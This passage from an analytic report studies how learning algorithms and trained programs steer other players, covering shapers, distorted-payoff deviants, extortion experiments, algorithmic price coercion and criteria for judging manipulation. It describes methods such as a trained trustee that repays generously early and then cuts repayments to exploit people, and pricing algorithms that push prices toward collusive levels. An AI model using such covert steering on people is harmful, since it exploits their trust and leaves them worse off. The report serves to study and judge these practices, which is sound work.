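A steering player therefore has a reason to be egalitarian towards another steering player and selfish towards a learner. Levi and colleagues built an algorithm, WelFuSe, that tries several welfare functions and keeps those that yield the highest payoff for itself. In chicken, two copies of WelFuSe dropped the selfish function and avoided the crash. Against a naive learner, WelFuSe returned to the selfish function and did as well as ordinary shaping, so the learner was no better off than under ordinary shaping.

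In another of their games, the Tandem game, when both players steer, each is better off being egalitarian than selfish, whichever the other chooses. Two selfish players get −30 each, and two egalitarian players get 0 each. If only one is selfish, it gets −6.24 and the other gets −11.24.

No single welfare function works in every game. Suppose two friends would each rather attend a concert together than alone, but disagree about which one. Each gets 2 at their own favourite and 1 at the other's, and both get 0 if they go separately. If both lead, each goes to their own favourite and gets 0. The egalitarian function doesn't help them choose, because the lower payoff is 1 at either concert. Levi and colleagues instead have both players minimise the difference between their payoffs. Both then randomise and average 2/3. This is more than the 0 they get when both lead, but a player who followed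 the other's choice would get 1.

Two players could avoid a clash between leaders if both only learned instead of trying to steer. Brown and colleagues ask when this is stable, meaning that neither player would gain much by giving up its no-swap-regret algorithm. A player can earn about its Stackelberg value against such an algorithm, but no more, so mutual learning is stable only if both players already earn about that much.

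In the prisoner's dilemma they do, since both values are 1. In the stag hunt, both values are 4, so two learners who have settled on stag have no reason to change, but two who have settled on hare have one. Brown and colleagues therefore give separate conditions for some pair of no-swap-regret algorithms to be stable and for every pair to be stable.

Mutual learning is unstable in almost every game where all Nash equilibria involve randomising, and it can also be unstable in other games, such as chicken. In chicken, each player's Stackelberg value is 4 but their combined payoff is never more than 6, so at least one learner would always gain by starting to lead, although they crash if both do.

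### Groups with more than one shaper

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended the Shaper method to groups of three to five players, made up of shapers and naive learners. A group with one shaper usually reached a higher combined payoff than a group of learners alone, but this advantage shrank as the groups grew. In all the three-player games, the shaper exploited the learners.

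They then varied the number of shapers. In their group version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives every other player 2. The combined payoff was highest when about a third of the players were shapers, and it fell when shapers became the majority and exploited the remaining learners.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose that five players would all defect if nobody steered, and that every shaper defects while getting every learner to cooperate. Compared with defection by all five, the payoffs change as follows:

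| Shapers | Learners | Each shaper | Each learner | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +8 | +5 | +28 |
| 2 | 3 | +6 | +3 | +21 |
| 3 | 2 | +4 | +1 | +14 |
| 4 | 1 | +2 | −1 | +7 |

The learners benefit from each other's cooperation, so they do better than if everyone defected as long as there are at least two of them. Replacing a learner with a shaper removes one cooperator, and a single remaining learner does worse than if everyone defected. In this simplified case, one shaper is always best. Real shapers may not get every learner to cooperate, which could explain why the best share of shapers in the experiments was closer to a third than a fifth.

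In Snowdrift, one player can clear a blocked road, and players who don't shovel still benefit. Adding more shapers raised the combined payoff in this game. Souly and colleagues attribute this to extra shapers making it easier to settle which learner would do the work. Exploiting a learner raises the group's total here because someone has to clear the road.

Extra shapers brought no such improvement in a shared-resource game and a group stag hunt, where cooperation is worthwhile only if enough players join in. In this stag hunt, unlike the two-player version, a player can do better by staying at home when the others hunt. In a group of three, each hunter gives up 3 and adds 2 to every player's share of the catch, provided that at least two hunt. If the other two hunt, the third player gets 3 by joining them and 4 by staying at home.

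In the three-player games, two shapers managed to coordinate. One cooperated, accepting the lower payoff to avoid a bad outcome for everyone, while the other defected. Coordination failed when there were more players or more shapers. The shapers in each group had trained together as a team, with selection favouring the most successful teams. Shapers trained separately might find it even harder to coordinate.

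### One steering player and several learners

A steering player can do worse when there are more learners to steer. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that a player can usually guarantee about the Stackelberg value against one no-regret learner, but that this guarantee fails with two because the learners also respond to each other.

In one of his examples, one learner chooses Top or Bottom and the other chooses Left or Right. Each learner gets 1 if they play Top and Left or Bottom and Right, and 0 otherwise. The steering player has only one action, so it cannot influence them. Its payoffs are:

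| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 0 |

In every Nash equilibrium between the learners, the steering player averages 0. But the learners can instead repeat a cycle of Top and Left, then Bottom and Right, then Bottom and Left. Neither learner has any swap regret in this cycle. For example, the learner who chooses between Top and Bottom faces Left and Right equally often when it plays Bottom, so Top would have given it the same total payoff in those rounds. The steering player averages −1/3. Each learner averages 2/3, although both learners could have had 1 by settling on one of the outcomes that give them that payoff.

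The cycle is a correlated equilibrium between the learners. D'Andrea proves that a steering player can guarantee itself about the payoff its best fixed commitment would earn if the learners settled on the correlated equilibrium that is worst for that player. In the example, this guarantee is −1/3.

With several learners, a steering player can also gain by varying its play even if each learner has no swap regret. It could not do this against just one such learner. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two learners. In each round, the steering player and both learners choose 0 or 1. Each learner gets 1 if it matches the steering player, and the steering player gets 1 if the learners choose differently.

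Both learners use the same no-swap-regret algorithm and see the steering player's past choices. They therefore play 1 with the same probability $p$ but randomize independently, so their choices differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. This probability is highest, at one half, when $p$ is one half. If the steering player alternates between 0 and 1, the numbers of 0s and 1s the learners have seen never differ by more than one. The learners therefore keep $p$ close to one half, and the steering player's average payoff is almost 0.5.

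If the steering player instead chooses at random with equal probabilities, one number takes the lead by chance. Both learners then lean towards that number and agree more often. By a rough calculation, the steering player averages about 0.49. Longer games do not close the gap, because the typical lead grows like $\sqrt{T}$ while the algorithm's learning rate shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. If the steering player favours one number, the learners agree even more often.

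Both learners average about 0.5 whether the steering player alternates or chooses evenly at random. The learners are jointly manipulable, as Collina and colleagues define it, because the steering player earns more by adapting than by repeating a fixed mixture. In this example, though, the manipulation does not lower the learners' payoffs. Collina and colleagues value protection against manipulation mainly because it makes the steering player's behaviour simpler to deal with. They are thinking of sellers on an online marketplace whose owner knows more than the sellers do.

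Their remedy is a set of algorithms that the learners use together. In each round, the learners compute the same Nash equilibrium of a specially constructed game and play their parts in it. After $T$ rounds, the average pattern of play is within $\sqrt{2/T}$ of a set of outcomes where the learners are in equilibrium with each other and the steering player cannot gain by adapting. After 20,000 rounds, this distance is at most 0.01.

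The learners need to know one another's payoffs, but they don't need shared randomness or knowledge of the steering player's payoffs. In an extended version, each learner also monitors its own payoffs and switches to an individual no-swap-regret algorithm if it detects that another learner has departed from the plan. The main difficulty is computation. Collina and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithms can provide this joint protection in every game unless finding Nash equilibria is much easier than computer scientists believe.

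### A deviant among cooperative learners

A group that coordinates for its common benefit can still be exploited by one of its members. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, study an existing learning rule that leads a group to the outcome with the highest combined payoff, even though each player sees only its own actions and payoffs. The rule works in games where every subgroup can affect the payoff of someone outside it.

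Under this rule, each player is either content or discontent. A content player repeats its last action and very rarely experiments. If its payoff changes, it usually becomes discontent and starts choosing at random. A discontent player who receives a payoff of $u$, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The chance that two discontent players both settle on an outcome is therefore

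$$\varepsilon^{(1-u_1)+(1-u_2)},$$

which is highest where their combined payoff is highest.

Shah and Marden use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 0.5 each and mutual defection 0.2 each, while a lone defector gets 0.8 and its partner 0. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the players have a 1% chance of settling at mutual cooperation, 0.4% when only one cooperates, and 0.06% at mutual defection. As $\varepsilon$ gets smaller, the players spend almost all their time cooperating.

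One player can shift this process in its own favor by becoming harder to satisfy. If it doubles the exponent in its own chance of becoming content, the rule counts its payoff twice. Mutual cooperation then scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, while the outcome where only the partner cooperates scores 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the players settle on the second outcome. The player who made the change gains 0.3, while its partner loses 0.5 and falls below its security level of 0.2.

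Shah and Marden prove that every rule that finds the highest combined payoff from such limited information has this weakness in some games. A deviant can follow the same rule as everyone else but feed it distorted versions of its own payoffs:

| Who cooperates | True payoffs: deviant, partner | Deviant's payoff as entered | Total that the rule maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
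| Only the partner | 0.8, 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Only the deviant | 0, 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The partner cannot tell a player who distorts their payoffs from an honest player with different payoffs, so it settles on cooperating while the other player does not. If both players distort their payoffs, the rule favours the two outcomes where only one of them cooperates. Their combined payoff falls from 1 to 0.8, and one of them gets nothing.

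A deviant can also do damage without trying to gain. If one player always cooperates in this dilemma, its partner learns to defect and the deviant gets 0. In a three-player example, one player never changes its action, so a second player's payoff no longer depends on what the third does. The second player then raises its own payoff by 0.1, which lowers the third's by 0.8. A player who acts at random keeps changing the others' payoffs, so they never settle. Shah and Marden suggest that groups may need to communicate or coordinate to withstand deviants, because players who see only their own payoffs cannot detect them.

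## How do people fare when a program steers them?

The learners so far have followed rules that somebody wrote down or trained. People come with no such rule, so a program that steers them needs a model of how they choose. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, proceed in three steps:

1. They record people playing a game and train a small neural network to predict each person's next choice.
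2. They train a second network by reinforcement learning to steer the first, because training it on people directly would take far too many games.
3. They let the second network play against new people, while the first keeps track of what each person has experienced.

In the simplest test, 157 people each chose between two squares 100 times while a program steered them toward one of the squares, the target. The program had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, but it could choose when. It tended to reward the target when people were likely to pick it, and the other square when they were unlikely to pick that one. People picked the target 70% of the time. The timing has to suit the learner. A model of human choice picked the target 58% of the time when steered by a program trained against Q-learning, the rule in Littman and Stone's experiments, and 76% of the time when steered by the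 program trained on the model itself.

### A trustee that repays too little

A second test, a trust game, shows how steering affected people's earnings as well as their choices. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units, worth one cent each, and could send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee repaid 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum.

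Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people play with a trustee that repaid at random, and used these games to build their model. They then trained two trustees. One maximised its own earnings and played with 209 new people. The other minimised the gap between its total earnings and the person's, and played with 155. proto.life's *Artificial Intelligence Is Learning to Manipulate You* (2021) gives approximate averages for the trustee's earnings and for the two players' total. The other columns follow by arithmetic, since each unit sent adds 2 to the total:

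| Trustee | Person sent, out of 200 | Trustee earned | Person earned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised its own earnings | 108 | 270 | 145 | 415 |
| Aimed for equal earnings | 135 | 230 | 240 | 470 |
| Repaid at random | 125 | 190 | 260 | 450 |

A person who sends nothing keeps 200 units, which is the security level. The selfish trustee left people about 55 units below that level on average. The two players' total was 215 units higher than if the person had sent nothing, and the trustee took that whole gain plus the 55 units people lost.

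It did so by repaying generously in the early rounds and then cutting its repayments sharply. If someone sent very little at first, it repaid up to 75% to encourage them. In the last round it repaid nothing. Over the whole game it repaid about a sixth of the tripled money, but people needed a third to break even. The experiment does not show how much of the 270 came from good timing, because the comparison trustee repaid at random rather than repaying little throughout.

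People earned 40 units more than their security level with the trustee that aimed for equal earnings, and even more with the random trustee, which gave back about half of the tripled money. Switching from the random trustee to the equal one raised total earnings by 20 units but lowered the person's earnings by 20, because the person had been getting more than an equal share.

### People who would not pay up

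Hilbe and colleagues tested fixed extortionate and generous strategies on 60 biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without being told that the partner was a program. The payoffs were the familiar 3, 0, 5 and 1, at ten euro cents a point. Under strong extortion the program's gain over mutual defection was three times the student's, and under mild extortion one and a half times. The generous programs bore the larger part of any shortfall from mutual cooperation in the same proportions. The averages per round were:

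| Program | Program earned | Student earned | Student's payoff from always cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 1.92 | 1.28 | 1.91 |
| Mild extortion | 2.08 | 1.72 | 2.54 |
| Mild generosity | 2.35 | 2.57 | 3 |
| Strong generosity | 2.37 | 2.80 | 3 |

(The students' payoffs under the two strong programs come from their average cash earnings, and those under the two mild ones from the relation that the program enforces.)

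Students facing strong extortion earned a little more than they would have from mutual defection, but by not cooperating fully they gave up about 0.63 per round, or €3.80 over the game. The extorting program lost far more, since it would have earned 3.73 per round if they had cooperated fully. Each ten-point drop in a student's cooperation rate lowered the student's payoff by about 0.11 per round and the program's by about 0.29.

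Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with the extortioners and in 68% with the generous programs, although the financial incentives to cooperate were similar. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing against extortioners never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 playing against generous programs. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the lower cooperation with extortioners as costly punishment. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions.

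Ordinary reciprocity could produce much of the same pattern without any wish to punish. Students cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. Once both players have defected, an extortioner never cooperates first, so the student has to restart cooperation by cooperating alone, for a payoff of 0. The strongly generous program cooperates after mutual defection 36% of the time. A student who copies the program's last move will therefore stay stuck in mutual defection with the extortioner but return to cooperation with the generous program.

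### When extortion paid

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the two strong treatments with 256 students in China. They varied the length of the game and whether students knew that they were playing a fixed computer program. The program that earned more for itself was:

| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Students not told** | Generous | Generous |
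| **Students told** | No clear difference | Extortionate |

In the long games with informed students, the extortioner averaged 2.94 and the generous program 2.26. The enforced relations imply that students earned about 1.65 against the extortioner and 2.75 against the generous program. Even in these games, then, students facing extortion earned about 1.1 less per round. But they earned more than the German students who had resisted the same program, who earned 1.28, because giving in raised both players' payoffs.

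The two experiments used the same payoffs and the same strong strategies, so these cannot explain why the results disagree. The choice of students cannot explain it either, at least on its own, because Wang and colleagues reproduced the earlier result under the earlier conditions.

The length of the game matters because the programs randomise, so people need many rounds to work out what cooperation is worth against them. Informed students facing extortion cooperated in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. But cooperation fell over 500 rounds among students who played the extortioner without knowing what it was.

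The informed students learned both that their partner was a machine and that its strategy was fixed. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. The students may instead have seen no point in disciplining a partner that could not change. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because no group played with a human partner they knew was following a fixed strategy.

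Evidence from bargaining gives the first explanation little support. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), people bargained over 100 points for ten rounds, either with each other or with an agent based on a GPT model. They were about as willing to accept an unfair offer from the agent as from a person, and more willing to accept unfair offers from it when its earnings could go to another participant. However, bargaining is a different game, and players were rematched each round.

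### When the extortioner is a person

*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports an experiment between people, where an extortioner could in principle give way when a partner resisted. Partners often defected at a loss to themselves, but they did not recover that loss, because extortioners became no more cooperative by the end. Without a €10 bonus that some players received on top of their payoffs, the extortioners would have earned less than generous players did.

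D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down. Unequal power also helps the extortioner. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the more powerful players earned 27.1 cents if they extorted their partners and 22.1 if they did not. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1, so they lost slightly more than the extortioners gained.

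### A planner that recommends links

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, used a similar method, but mainly to raise the group's earnings. They fitted simulated players to human data, trained a "social planner" on them, and tested it on 208 people in groups of about 16.

Each person was linked to some of the others and chose in every round whether to cooperate with all of their neighbours or none. Cooperating cost 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. After each round, the planner recommended links to add or remove, and people could refuse. Groups in all conditions started out cooperating about 70% of the time. By round 15 the rates were:

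| Who recommends links | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|
| Nobody (fixed links) | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 57.0% |
| A rule that separates cooperators from defectors | 61.2% |
| The trained planner | 77.7% |

Groups with the trained planner also earned more than the other groups, and their earnings were spread more equally among members. Defectors benefited too, and on average they never earned less per round than cooperators.

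A link between two cooperators earns each of them 0.05 per round. In a link between a cooperator and a defector, the cooperator loses 0.05 and the defector gains 0.10. The planner recommended many of these mixed links early on and fewer later, moving defectors into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators. Cooperators lost a little on these links at first, and gained if their new neighbours began to cooperate. Average payoffs were higher with the planner, but some people who kept cooperating with defectors might still have earned more in another group.

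McKee and colleagues then summarized the planner's behavior as a simple rule based only on the round number and whether the two people had just cooperated. In a further 14 groups, the rule worked about as well as the original planner. Cooperation fell steeply when people were linked as densely as possible. A group could therefore get these benefits from a planner whose rule its members can read.

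### Playing with language models

*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) later used the two-squares test and the trust game on language models, so that the model was the one being steered. Other recent experiments pair people with language models. Nobody trained these models to steer their human partners, but some of the results show what happened to people's earnings.

In Anwar and Georgalos (2026), *Playing Against the Machine*, 180 people played the prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2, knowing that it was an AI, and 54 played with each other. Players got 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got 0. Each person played seven games, and every round had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

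People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds without chat, and in 84% when they could chat with it before each game. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of people always defected without chat and that almost nobody did with it. The increase in cooperation probably raised people's earnings, because GPT-5.2's play was closest to tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat in a five-round game, always cooperating earns 30 points per round and always defecting earns 21.

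Chatting with GPT-5.2 before every round brought people's cooperation to 85%, and both players cooperated in 83% of rounds. These rates imply that people averaged between about 27.5 and 30.5 points per round. People who chatted with a human partner before every round averaged about 26. The gap is small and may partly reflect location, since the GPT-5.2 group were students in Lancaster and the others were in Birmingham.

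People also resisted less than they said they would. They nearly always kept promises to cooperate, but when their partner defected, they carried out threats to punish only about half of the time. When players could chat before every round, an estimated 40% of people facing GPT-5.2 cooperated whatever their partner did, compared with 15% of those facing a human. These estimates are uncertain because so few games left mutual cooperation that unconditional cooperators are hard to distinguish from people who would have retaliated. Unconditional cooperators lost little here because GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, but they could have lost a great deal with a partner like the selfish trustee.

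Some bargaining results are less favourable to people. Fu and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Chen and Huang in which people acted as retailers and negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with language-model suppliers. In most conditions, the outcomes were similar to those between two people. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange formal offers, the suppliers got higher prices and a larger share of the surplus.

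### Beyond an hour in the laboratory

The selfish trustee cost people about 55 cents each, and Hilbe and colleagues' game took about an hour. People might watch a partner more closely if their savings were at stake, or less closely if the game ran in the background for years. Among Wang and colleagues' informed students, extortion earned clearly more than generosity in 500-round games but not in 60-round games, so results from either length may not hold in a much longer relationship.

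The programs also stopped learning before they met the people they were tested on. A company that steers its customers can keep updating its model of them, while customers can compare experiences and warn each other. Most of these experiments also gave people no way to leave a bad partner, though in McKee and colleagues' game they could at least refuse a link. Wang and colleagues point out that people would need an outside option to escape extortion.

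Finally, the experimenters set the payoffs, so anyone can check whether a person ended up above or below the security level. Outside the laboratory, it may be unclear what someone gained from an evening on an app, or whether the app was steering them at all. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, presents a method for auditing the timing of rewards for signs of covert steering. Even if an audit detected steering, it would not show whether the person had lost by it.

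## What separates harmful manipulation from helpful equilibrium selection?

An audit can detect steering without establishing whether it is objectionable. A hunter who draws a partner away from hares and a principal who stops paying an agent both use the other player's record of past payoffs, but few people would judge them the same way. Five criteria might separate such cases: the learner's payoff, its regret, the division of the gains, whether the steering would still work if disclosed, and its effect on people outside the game.

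### The learner's payoff

The simplest criterion is whether steering leaves the learner worse off than it otherwise would have been. Payoffs are easy to check, and if a bidding algorithm has earned more money, its owner seems to have little reason to object.

Whether steering leaves a partner worse off than it would otherwise be depends on what "otherwise" means. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that gives in to an extortioner with k = 3 earns more than it would from mutual defection but less than from mutual cooperation. Philosophers face the same choice of comparison when they ask whether an exploiter harms the victim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), the victim may be better off than with no deal and still worse off than with a fair one. Which comparison matters is a moral question that can't be answered from the payoff table.

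A learner can also lose without anyone wronging it. In the quantity duopoly, one firm's commitment to a larger output cuts its rival's profit from 16 to 9, but this looks like ordinary competition. The price falls from 4 to 3, and the customers' surplus (what the product is worth to them minus what they pay) rises from 32 to 40.5. That gain is larger than the drop of 5 in the firms' combined profit.

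### Regret

Regret measures how much more the learner could have earned by acting differently, given what its partner actually did, so using it doesn't require choosing a reference point. The learner's owner can calculate it from a log of the game, without knowing the steering player's payoffs or guessing what would have happened without steering. A learner with no swap regret is also partly protected, because a single steering player can then earn no more than its Stackelberg value.

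This criterion fails when the partner reacts to the learner's moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, it ranks three partners in the wrong order:

| Partner | Learner | Learner's payoff | Learner's external regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Always defects | 1 | 0 |
| Extorts with k = 3 | Always cooperates | 1.91 | 1.64 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | Always cooperates | 3 | 2 |

The learner has the most regret against the partner who treats it best. The regret formula holds the partner's moves fixed, so against the extortioner it gives constant defection a payoff of 3.55, when it would really have earned 1. Comparing whole strategies and letting the partner respond to each would require knowing the partner's rule, so the log alone is not enough.

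A player can also suffer a loss that regret doesn't measure. The buyer who pays the full value of every item has no external regret, even when the best fixed price would have left the buyer with 0.2 per round.

### The division of the gains

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a deal can benefit both sides and still be exploitative. In the standard example, a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker would rather pay than die, but the seller still seems to take unfair advantage. Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma is similar. Both players do better than under mutual defection, but the learner gets only a quarter of their combined gain of 3.64.

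A fair share is harder to define. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9% of the surplus from buying the water, so an equal-split rule would imply that the hiker is exploiting the seller. The same problem arises in price leadership, where the follower gets 89% of the two firms' combined gain although it only responded to the leader's price.

John Nash's bargaining solution selects the outcome with the largest product of the two players' gains over the status quo. Starting from mutual defection, mutual cooperation scores 2 × 2 = 4, and extortion with k = 3 scores 2.73 × 0.91, or about 2.5. The ranking stays the same if we measure one player's payoffs in different units, which is an advantage over adding the two players' payoffs. But the solution takes the status quo as given. In chicken, a steering player who has forced a series of crashes can count the learner's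 rise in payoff from 0 to 1 as a gain, although the learner was getting 4 before the crashes began.

Wertheimer's own standard is the price that a competitive market would set if neither side could take special advantage of the other's ignorance or need. This standard is clear for the auction with a learning buyer, because competing sellers would push the price down towards their costs. It is less clear for a game between two players with no market around them. If many extortioners competed for the same learner, k would presumably move towards 1, but this is a guess about a different game.

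Some philosophers doubt that a bad division can make a deal worse than no deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this position the non-worseness claim and reports that most theorists of exploitation are sceptical of it. On this view, if the extortioner has every right to defect in all rounds, which would leave the learner with 1, then giving the learner 1.91 can't be worse. The claim applies only if both sides benefit and consent and nobody else bears a cost. A learner that doesn't know it is being steered has not obviously consented, and when two firms raise their prices, their customers bear a cost.

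### Would it work in the open?

The disclosure criterion is whether the steering would still work if the learner knew the plan. A commitment to hunt stag would work even better if disclosed, because the partner would switch at once. A free-fall contract, however, depends on the agent not foreseeing when the pay will stop. The argument for this criterion is that the learner has a real reason to go along with a plan that works when disclosed, while a plan that needs secrecy relies on the learner making a mistake.

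The philosopher Alan Strudler similarly proposed that an influence is manipulative if it works "only because the person is unaware of" the chain of events behind it. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes this view along with others that define manipulation as hidden influence.

Open steering can still be harmful. An established firm that commits to a low price wants a potential entrant to know it, and the entrant's payoff falls from 1 to 0. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other driver with a payoff of 1 instead of 4. Disclosure can also help an extortioner. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, extortion clearly outperformed generosity only in the long games where students knew they were playing a fixed program.

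Hidden steering can also help the agent. In the contract with light, medium and heavy effort, free fall gives the agent 2 per round, compared with 0 under the principal's best fixed contract. If the agent foresaw the plan, the principal would do better to offer the fixed contract.

The answer also depends on when the learner finds out. A mean-based algorithm cannot act on an announcement, so we have to ask what its owner would do. An owner who heard about the free fall at round 750 would switch the algorithm off. But an owner who heard before the first round, and had to choose one algorithm for the whole game, would keep the mean-based one because an algorithm with no swap regret would earn about 0. In the auction, an owner in the same position would replace the algorithm if the best fixed price would leave the buyer with 0.2 and full extraction would leave it with nothing. Asking the owner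 in advance therefore gives different answers for the contract and the auction, though both plans rely on the learner adapting slowly.

### People outside the game

Both players gain in the stag hunt and in price leadership, but in price leadership their customers lose. The leader's price rises from 4 to 4.29 and the follower's from 4 to 4.07. Customers buy about eight units of each product, so they lose about 2.8 in total, more than twice the 1.3 that the firms gain. Any criterion based only on the two players' payoffs leaves out this loss.

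The harm can be much greater if the steering player can react quickly. The working paper *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) studies a firm whose algorithm responds to a rival's price before the rival can change it. The rival maximises only its current profit, so the two firms cannot collude in the usual way, which requires both to look ahead. The fast firm sets a target price for the rival. If the rival charges any other price, the algorithm undercuts it by playing the fast firm's best response.

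In their example, each firm sells 1 minus 0.75 times its own price plus 0.5 times the other's, at no cost. The fast firm can react instantly and is fully committed to its algorithm. The last column follows from the demand formula by arithmetic:

| | Prices: fast firm, rival | Profits: fast firm, rival | Customers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous pricing | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0 |
| Fast algorithm | 1.93, 2.15 | 1.21, 0.76 | 1.27 |
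| Collusion | 2.00, 2.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.25 |

The rival gains 0.01, so it has no reason to resist. Customers lose slightly more than they would under collusion, because the fast firm pushes the rival's price above the collusive level to draw customers to itself.

The rival does not need to know about the algorithm. Brown and MacKay also consider a rival that sees only its own prices and profits and gradually moves towards prices that earn more. When it tries a lower price, the fast firm lowers its price as well, so the rival wins few extra customers and learns that price cuts do not pay. The same learning rule would lead to competitive prices if the firms set prices simultaneously.

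Data from online retailers are consistent with this model but do not confirm it. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* finds, using hourly prices from large online retailers including Amazon and Walmart, that retailers with faster pricing charge less than slower ones. The fast firm also charges less in the example above, but the same pattern appears in the simpler model in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023), where algorithms can raise prices in competitive equilibrium without collusion.

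Prices can also rise without threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers of the same product, where the cheaper one serves the whole market. Production is free, and customers will pay up to 1. In a single round, competition pushes the price close to 0. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, and the other draws a new price at random each round from a fixed distribution.

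Suppose the random seller is equally likely to choose any price between 0 and 1. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, so it learns to charge 1/2 and earns 1/4. The random seller makes the sale whenever its price is below 1/2, and earns 1/8 on average. Customers pay 3/8 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price to almost zero.

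A better distribution earns the random seller more. For each price p between some level c and 1, let the chance that its price is above p be c/p. The learner then earns p × c/p = c whatever it charges in this range, and a slight tilt of the distribution is enough to make a price just below 1 its best choice. The random seller earns

$$\int_c^1 p\cdot\frac{c}{p^2}\,dp \;=\; c\ln\frac1c ,$$

which is highest when c is 1/e, or about 0.37. Both sellers then earn 0.37, and customers pay an average of 2/e, or about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found nearly the same figures numerically for markets with up to 200 possible prices. What they prove for all such markets is weaker: each seller gets at least some fixed fraction of the monopoly revenue.

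Economists have usually used "collusion" to mean schemes that reward high prices and punish price cuts. A seller that ignores its rival's prices cannot punish price cuts. Other researchers have proposed low swap regret as a sign that a pricing algorithm is not colluding, and two sellers who both have no swap regret reach competitive prices. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that if only one seller has this guarantee, the other's best response leads to prices near the monopoly level. The seller with the guarantee then has no regret, does better than it would in competition, and would not change its algorithm if it knew the other seller's plan. By the criteria here, only the effect on outsiders is clearly objectionable.

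*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* studies payments between learners, which can have a similar effect on a seller. Suppose two bidders compete in an auction where the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. The item is worth 1 to the first bidder and 0.8 to the second. If both bid what the item is worth to them, the first wins and keeps 0.2, the second gets nothing, and the seller receives 0.8. Now suppose the first bidder keeps bidding 1 and pays the second bidder's algorithm 0.1 whenever it bids 0. The algorithm does best by bidding 0, so the first bidder gets 0.9, the second gets 0.1, and the seller gets nothing.

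However, effects on outsiders cannot replace the other criteria. In the quantity duopoly, customers gain because the follower loses. Many games also have no outsiders, so the criterion cannot be used there to judge how the steering player treats the learner.

### Five cases compared

The following table is this report's own analysis, not a finding from any cited work. It uses the contract with light, medium and heavy effort, and regret is per round. Bold entries count against the steering.

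| | Learner's payoff | Learner's regret | Learner's share of the joint gain | Works if disclosed? | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, from hare to stag | 4, up from 3 | None | 50% | Yes | None in the game |
| Price leadership | 33.2, up from 32 | None | 89% | Yes | **Customers lose 2.8** |
| Three-action game | 0, against 0 to 0.02 under the best fixed commitment | **Swap regret 0.49** | **None** | **No** | None in the game |
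| Free-fall contract | 2, up from 0 | **Swap regret 1** | 57% | **No** | None in the game |
| Extortion, k = 3 | 1.91, up from 1 | **External regret 1.64** | **25%** | Yes | None in the game |

Only the stag hunt meets all five criteria. The payoff column gives no clear reason to object to any of the cases, but this depends on the reference points. The three-action plan would count as a loss compared with the Nash equilibrium in which the learner plays Middle, and extortion would count as a loss compared with mutual cooperation.

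The regret and disclosure criteria both count against the three-action plan and the free-fall contract, because both plans have the learner act on an outdated record. Extortion also leaves the learner with high regret, but it passes the disclosure criterion because a selfish learner who knew the extortioner's rule would still cooperate. The division of the gains counts against extortion but not against the free-fall contract, where the agent gets more than half. Whether someone objects to the contract or to extortion will therefore depend on whether they care more about secrecy or unequal gains.

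Each case represents a class of games, and the entries could differ between games in the same class. For instance, in the simpler free-fall example with only moderate and full effort, the agent never gains and may lose.

### Payoffs and process

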